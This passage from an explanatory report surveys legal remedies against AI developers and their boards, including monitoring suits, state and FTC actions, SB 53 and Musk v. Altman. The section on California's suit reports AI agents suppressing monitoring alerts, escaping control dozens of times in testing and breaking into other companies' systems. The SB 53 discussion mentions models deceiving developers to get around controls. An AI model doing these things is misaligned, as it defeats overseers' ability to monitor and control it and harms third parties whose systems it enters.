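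Written limits would also have helped, because a specific charge such as "He told an executive on May 3 that the lawyers had approved an exemption, and they had not" is easier to defend to staff than a general loss of trust. This is perhaps the best practical argument for Carver's approach at an AI developer.

David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run financial companies, joined both of OpenAI's boards in July 2026. Christiano's appointment in September brought the Foundation's board to 11 members, by the count in *OpenAI Report Card*. Nine of them, including Altman, also sit on OpenAI Group's board, where dismissing him would now ordinarily take five votes.

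### Suing directors who failed to monitor

Stockholders can't dismiss a chief executive, but they can sue directors for ignoring a danger. Such a suit is usually derivative, meaning the stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The stockholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that too many directors couldn't decide fairly because they are implicated or depend too much on someone who is.

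The duty to monitor comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they made no effort to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they had one and consciously ignored the problems it reported. Either failure counts as bad faith and so breaches the duty of loyalty. This makes the claim hard to prove, but it also means that the company can't use its certificate to excuse directors from paying damages.

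For two decades, stockholders nearly always lost these cases. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. Three people had died after eating its ice cream, which was contaminated with listeria. Managers had received repeated warnings from tests, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it, and its minutes recorded no discussion of the warnings. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, so the directors had to make an effort to monitor it themselves and could not rely on management's compliance with routine food regulations. The case settled for $60 million. In 2021, a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, and that case settled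 for $237.5 million.

Keeping their models under control is arguably as "mission critical" as anything OpenAI or Anthropic does. A board that never discussed it would be in roughly the position of Blue Bell's board. But OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, so a stockholder could hardly argue that either board made no effort. The stockholder would have to show that directors knew of serious warnings and chose to do nothing.

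If the early warnings in the Hugging Face incident stopped with staff, directors could not have consciously ignored them. The law gives directors a reason to set up a reporting system, but one that works badly can protect them from liability nearly as well as one that works well. A later ruling, in a 2023 case about McDonald's, helps somewhat. Vice Chancellor Laster held that officers also have a duty of oversight, so a stockholder could sue an executive who knew about a danger in their own area and kept quiet.

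A breach of the board's own limit is also not enough by itself to make directors liable. Delaware judges are much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegal conduct than for misjudging a business risk. In 2009 they refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for missing the danger in subprime mortgages. SB 53 may therefore matter more than its $1 million penalty suggests. Because it requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks, directors who knowingly let management break one are now tolerating a violation of law.

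Directors of Meta, an AI developer, have already settled a case of this kind, though it was not about AI. After a privacy scandal broke in 2018, stockholders alleged that the directors had let the company violate a federal privacy order, and sought about $8 billion. The defendants, including Zuckerberg, settled for $190 million in 2025, on the second day of trial.

### Delaware's 2025 amendments

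A stockholder needs evidence before bringing a monitoring case. Delaware lets stockholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, and the Blue Bell plaintiff used this right to learn what the minutes left out. In March 2025 the state narrowed the right. A stockholder can now normally get minutes, the papers that went to the board, and certain other formal records, but usually can't get emails or chat messages unless the company failed to keep the formal records.

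Whether a stockholder can get staff messages as well as the board's papers could decide a case involving an AI developer. The most revealing records of the Hugging Face incident were probably the messages between the staff who saw the first signs of trouble. A stockholder who gets only the board's papers may find nothing useful in them. Directors who want to prove that they asked hard questions now have more reason to make sure the minutes record those questions.

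The same amendments strengthened Delaware's protection for deals in which insiders have a stake, provided that informed directors without a stake approve them in good faith. That protection may apply to deals at OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares. It also lists talks to buy power from Helion, a fusion company in which Altman's stake is worth about $1.7 billion. It calls this a pattern of self-dealing. If OpenAI's other directors knew the facts and approved the Cerebras contract, a stockholder who sued over it would probably lose.

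SpaceX's stockholders may have less access to the courts. Since 2025, Texas, where the company is incorporated, has allowed listed companies to bar derivative suits by anyone who owns less than a set share of the stock, up to 3%.

### Suing over a PBC's balance

Stockholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue directors for failing to balance the three interests. Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

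For a listed company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, so the $2 million alternative applies. That is 0.0002% of the company. A $2 million stake is 24,097 shares at Anthropic's offering price of $83, which a wealthy individual or a small pension fund could own.

OpenAI Group is not listed, so only the 2% test applies. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* puts the company's valuation at $852 billion, so a plaintiff would need about $17 billion of stock. Microsoft and the Foundation have that much, but few others do. If OpenAI Group goes public, the requirement will fall to $2 million of stock on the day it lists.

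A charity could therefore buy $2 million of Anthropic's stock and sue its directors for neglecting the public. It could probably challenge only decisions made after it bought the stock, because a derivative plaintiff must have owned stock when the decision was made. It would then have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person could have approved the decision. Even if it won, the court would normally order the directors to stop or reconsider, not to pay damages. An investor who thinks the directors care too much about the public could bring the same suit and would face the same test.

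No AI developer is publicly known to have faced a balancing suit. OpenAI Group's certificate contains a mission-only rule that replaces balancing on safety questions, and it is unclear whether section 367 would apply to a suit over that rule. A small stockholder could argue that section 367's ownership threshold covers only balancing claims. That stockholder would be asking a judge to make directors ignore the stockholder's own financial interest.

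### Stockholder proposals

Owners of much smaller stakes in listed companies can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet to report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI.

| Company | Meeting | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | 21% |
| Meta | May 2024 | 17% |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | 18% |

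All three proposals failed, but their percentages aren't directly comparable because Zuckerberg's shares carried about 61% of Meta's votes. The 17% in favor there was probably close to half of the votes cast by other shareholders. At Microsoft, where no founder controls the vote, 21% was a clear defeat. A different proposal there in December 2024, for a report on how the company obtains its training data, won about 36%.

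These proposals are normally advisory, so a board may ignore even one that passes. They asked for reports and would not have punished anyone. Still, directors can see from a 36% vote that large investors are worried, and some boards respond before the next meeting. Anthropic's new public stockholders will be able to submit such proposals too, although the founders can outvote them.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

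The attorneys general of California and Delaware don't need to own stock to enforce a limit. A coalition that includes the San Francisco Foundation argues in a petition that California's power to supervise charities covers OpenAI, even though it is incorporated in Delaware, because OpenAI built up its assets and does most of its work in California.

The restructuring agreements add specific promises. If OpenAI breaks one, California can ask a judge to order compliance, but the memorandum sets no fines. The missing annual report would be the easiest breach to prove, because a judge would only have to decide when it was due. A breach of the mission-only rule would be among the hardest, because the state would need evidence of what the directors considered.

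As a more drastic step, California could try to challenge the restructuring itself. The state's promise not to object, made in the memorandum, holds only if OpenAI left out no material fact during the review, and the attorney general "reserves all rights and waives none." If OpenAI concealed something important, the state could argue that the promise no longer binds it. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, charitable and civic groups, asked California in May 2026 to revisit the deal, citing evidence from the Musk trial (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)). But a judge would hesitate to undo a restructuring that investors have since relied on, and new evidence of bad management would not by itself prove that OpenAI misled the state.

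Neither state is publicly known to have gone to court over the agreements.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 also lets California seek penalties, but only the attorney general can sue for them. Anyone else who sees a violation can report it, with no guarantee that the state will act.

In February 2026, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the company had broken its own Preparedness Framework, something SB 53 forbids. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, the level at which the framework requires protections against unauthorized actions by the model before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project said OpenAI had gone ahead without those protections. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring them only for a model that could also work on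 its own for long periods, and said it had no evidence that this one could. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

The framework's drafters may have intended OpenAI's reading, but if so, they should have written the condition it relies on into the rule. The state has taken no public action on the complaint. A penalty would require proof that OpenAI broke the framework, and an ambiguous framework makes that difficult.

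### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, 118 days after the company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The suit is the most serious attempt so far by a public authority to hold an AI developer responsible for how it controls its models. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of violating California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems. The state also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

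According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own reports. The company told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and disclosed in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models reached private data on Australian government websites in June.

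OpenAI says it has investigated openly, published its findings and strengthened its safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the suit singles out one company for a problem "identified by every major AI lab." This is a fair objection to the state's choice of defendant, but a weaker defense to the claims themselves, since a widely known danger is easier to call foreseeable. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

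Neither claim depends on the restructuring agreements. SB 53 was probably too narrow to support the case, because its definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to bring out that behavior, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state could argue that this test was not designed to bring out such deception, since the models, as KQED puts it, "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. Under the older laws, the state does not need to make that argument.

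The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents against both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, the total would be $400,000. If the judge counted each of the more than 17,000 actions that Not For Private Gain says the agents took in the attack, the total would be about $85 million. Either amount would be small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Anything the Foundation paid would also come out of money meant for charity, which the attorney general seeking the penalties has a duty to protect.

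The rest of the request could hurt OpenAI more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An order could, for example, forbid OpenAI from testing its models' hacking ability without continuous monitoring. That limit would bind both the directors and management, and neither could repeal it.

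### Other states and the federal government

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026, and it also named Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT and hid its risks from the public. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled as of November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They want penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values, which nobody yet knows how to do.

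The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, served civil investigative demands on OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. These demands work like subpoenas and are not accusations of wrongdoing. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

If the FTC finds that a company deceived consumers, it usually negotiates a 20-year order, with larger penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order over privacy in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An order requiring OpenAI or Anthropic to keep its safety promises could therefore be more useful than an immediate fine. But the process would take longer than several generations of models last.

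The House Oversight Committee separately opened an investigation into Altman's investments, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine his dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and later Microsoft. He claimed that the first three had broken a charitable trust by using a nonprofit for private profit and had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the 2025 restructuring undone.

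A donor usually can't sue over how a charity uses a gift, because the attorney general does that for the public. Musk argued that he had given the money for a particular purpose, which created a trust he could enforce. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let him take that argument to trial.

Musk lost because the jury found that he had sued too late. The law allowed three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cutoff dates as August 2021 for the trust claim, August 2022 for enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. Musk said he didn't understand what was happening until 2023, while OpenAI said he should have known much earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury agreed with OpenAI on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation. The verdict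 was advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day. Musk said he would appeal.

The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, so the verdict neither clears the company nor stops an attorney general from raising the question. The trial still put the testimony of Sutskever, Murati and Kolter on the public record. A wealthy competitor paid for the litigation, and the public can't count on another to fund a similar case.

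### The suit by Public Citizen and others

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Like California, they rely on unfair competition and nuisance law, but they go much further by asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying any new models.

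California law lets a private party sue over unfair competition only after losing money or property. The nonprofits say they had to move resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The argument has a good precedent in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the state's Supreme Court held that staff time an organization diverts to respond to a threat to its mission can count as such a loss, provided it didn't spend the time preparing to sue. For the nuisance claim, a private plaintiff must also have suffered a special injury, different from everyone else's. An attorney general doesn't have to meet either requirement.

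Even if the nonprofits have standing, their case is difficult because a judge would have to halt much of an industry based on past break-ins and predictions of worse. Some of the best evidence is the warnings of the defendants' own leaders, which the complaint quotes. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four. When a chief executive says such things in public, the board needs to be able to show what it did about them.

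Most other people, including users and employees, can't enforce the restructuring agreements in court. Someone injured by a model can sue for that injury, but not to make the directors follow their own rules. One of the Foundation's directors might be able to sue for that, because California's Supreme Court held in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964) that a minority of a charity's trustees may sue the majority for misusing its assets. A court might apply Delaware law to OpenAI instead, so Kolter and Christiano should ask a lawyer, before any dispute arises, whether a director could sue.

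### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Who may use it | What they must prove | Speed | Use on an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a correction | The board; at OpenAI, also the SSC on safety | Nothing in court | Hours or days | The SSC has formally requested two delays, though not for a known breach |
| Cut pay | The board | Whatever the pay agreement requires | Usually the next pay review | Microsoft, 2024, at Nadella's request |
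| Dismiss the chief executive | The board | Nothing, though a contract may require severance pay | The same day | OpenAI, 2023; reversed in four days |
| Suit for failing to monitor | A stockholder, on the company's behalf | The directors acted in bad faith | Years | Meta, over privacy; settled in 2025 |
| Suit over a PBC's balance | Holders of 2%, or of $2 million in stock if that is less and the company is listed | The decision was uninformed, conflicted or beyond reason | Months or years | None known |
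| Stockholder proposal | Small stockholders of a listed company | Nothing; the vote is usually advisory | The next annual meeting | Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft; the AI proposals described above all failed |
| Enforce the restructuring agreements | California's and Delaware's attorneys general | OpenAI broke a commitment | Probably months | No public court action |
| SB 53 penalty | California's attorney general | The developer broke its framework or another duty under the law | Months or years | None known; a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex |
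| State suit over unfair competition or nuisance | A state's attorney general | Deceptive, unfair or unlawful conduct, or harm to the community | Months for a temporary order, years for a judgment | OpenAI; pending |
| Federal consumer protection order | The FTC | Deceptive or unfair conduct | Usually years | Facebook, over privacy; demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 |
| Charitable trust suit | An attorney general; sometimes a donor or trustee | Misuse of charitable assets, within the time limit | 21 months from filing to verdict for Musk | OpenAI; Musk sued too late |
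| Private suit over unfair competition or nuisance | Someone who lost money or property, or suffered a special injury | The same conduct, plus the plaintiff's own loss | Months for a temporary order, years for a judgment | Five developers; pending |
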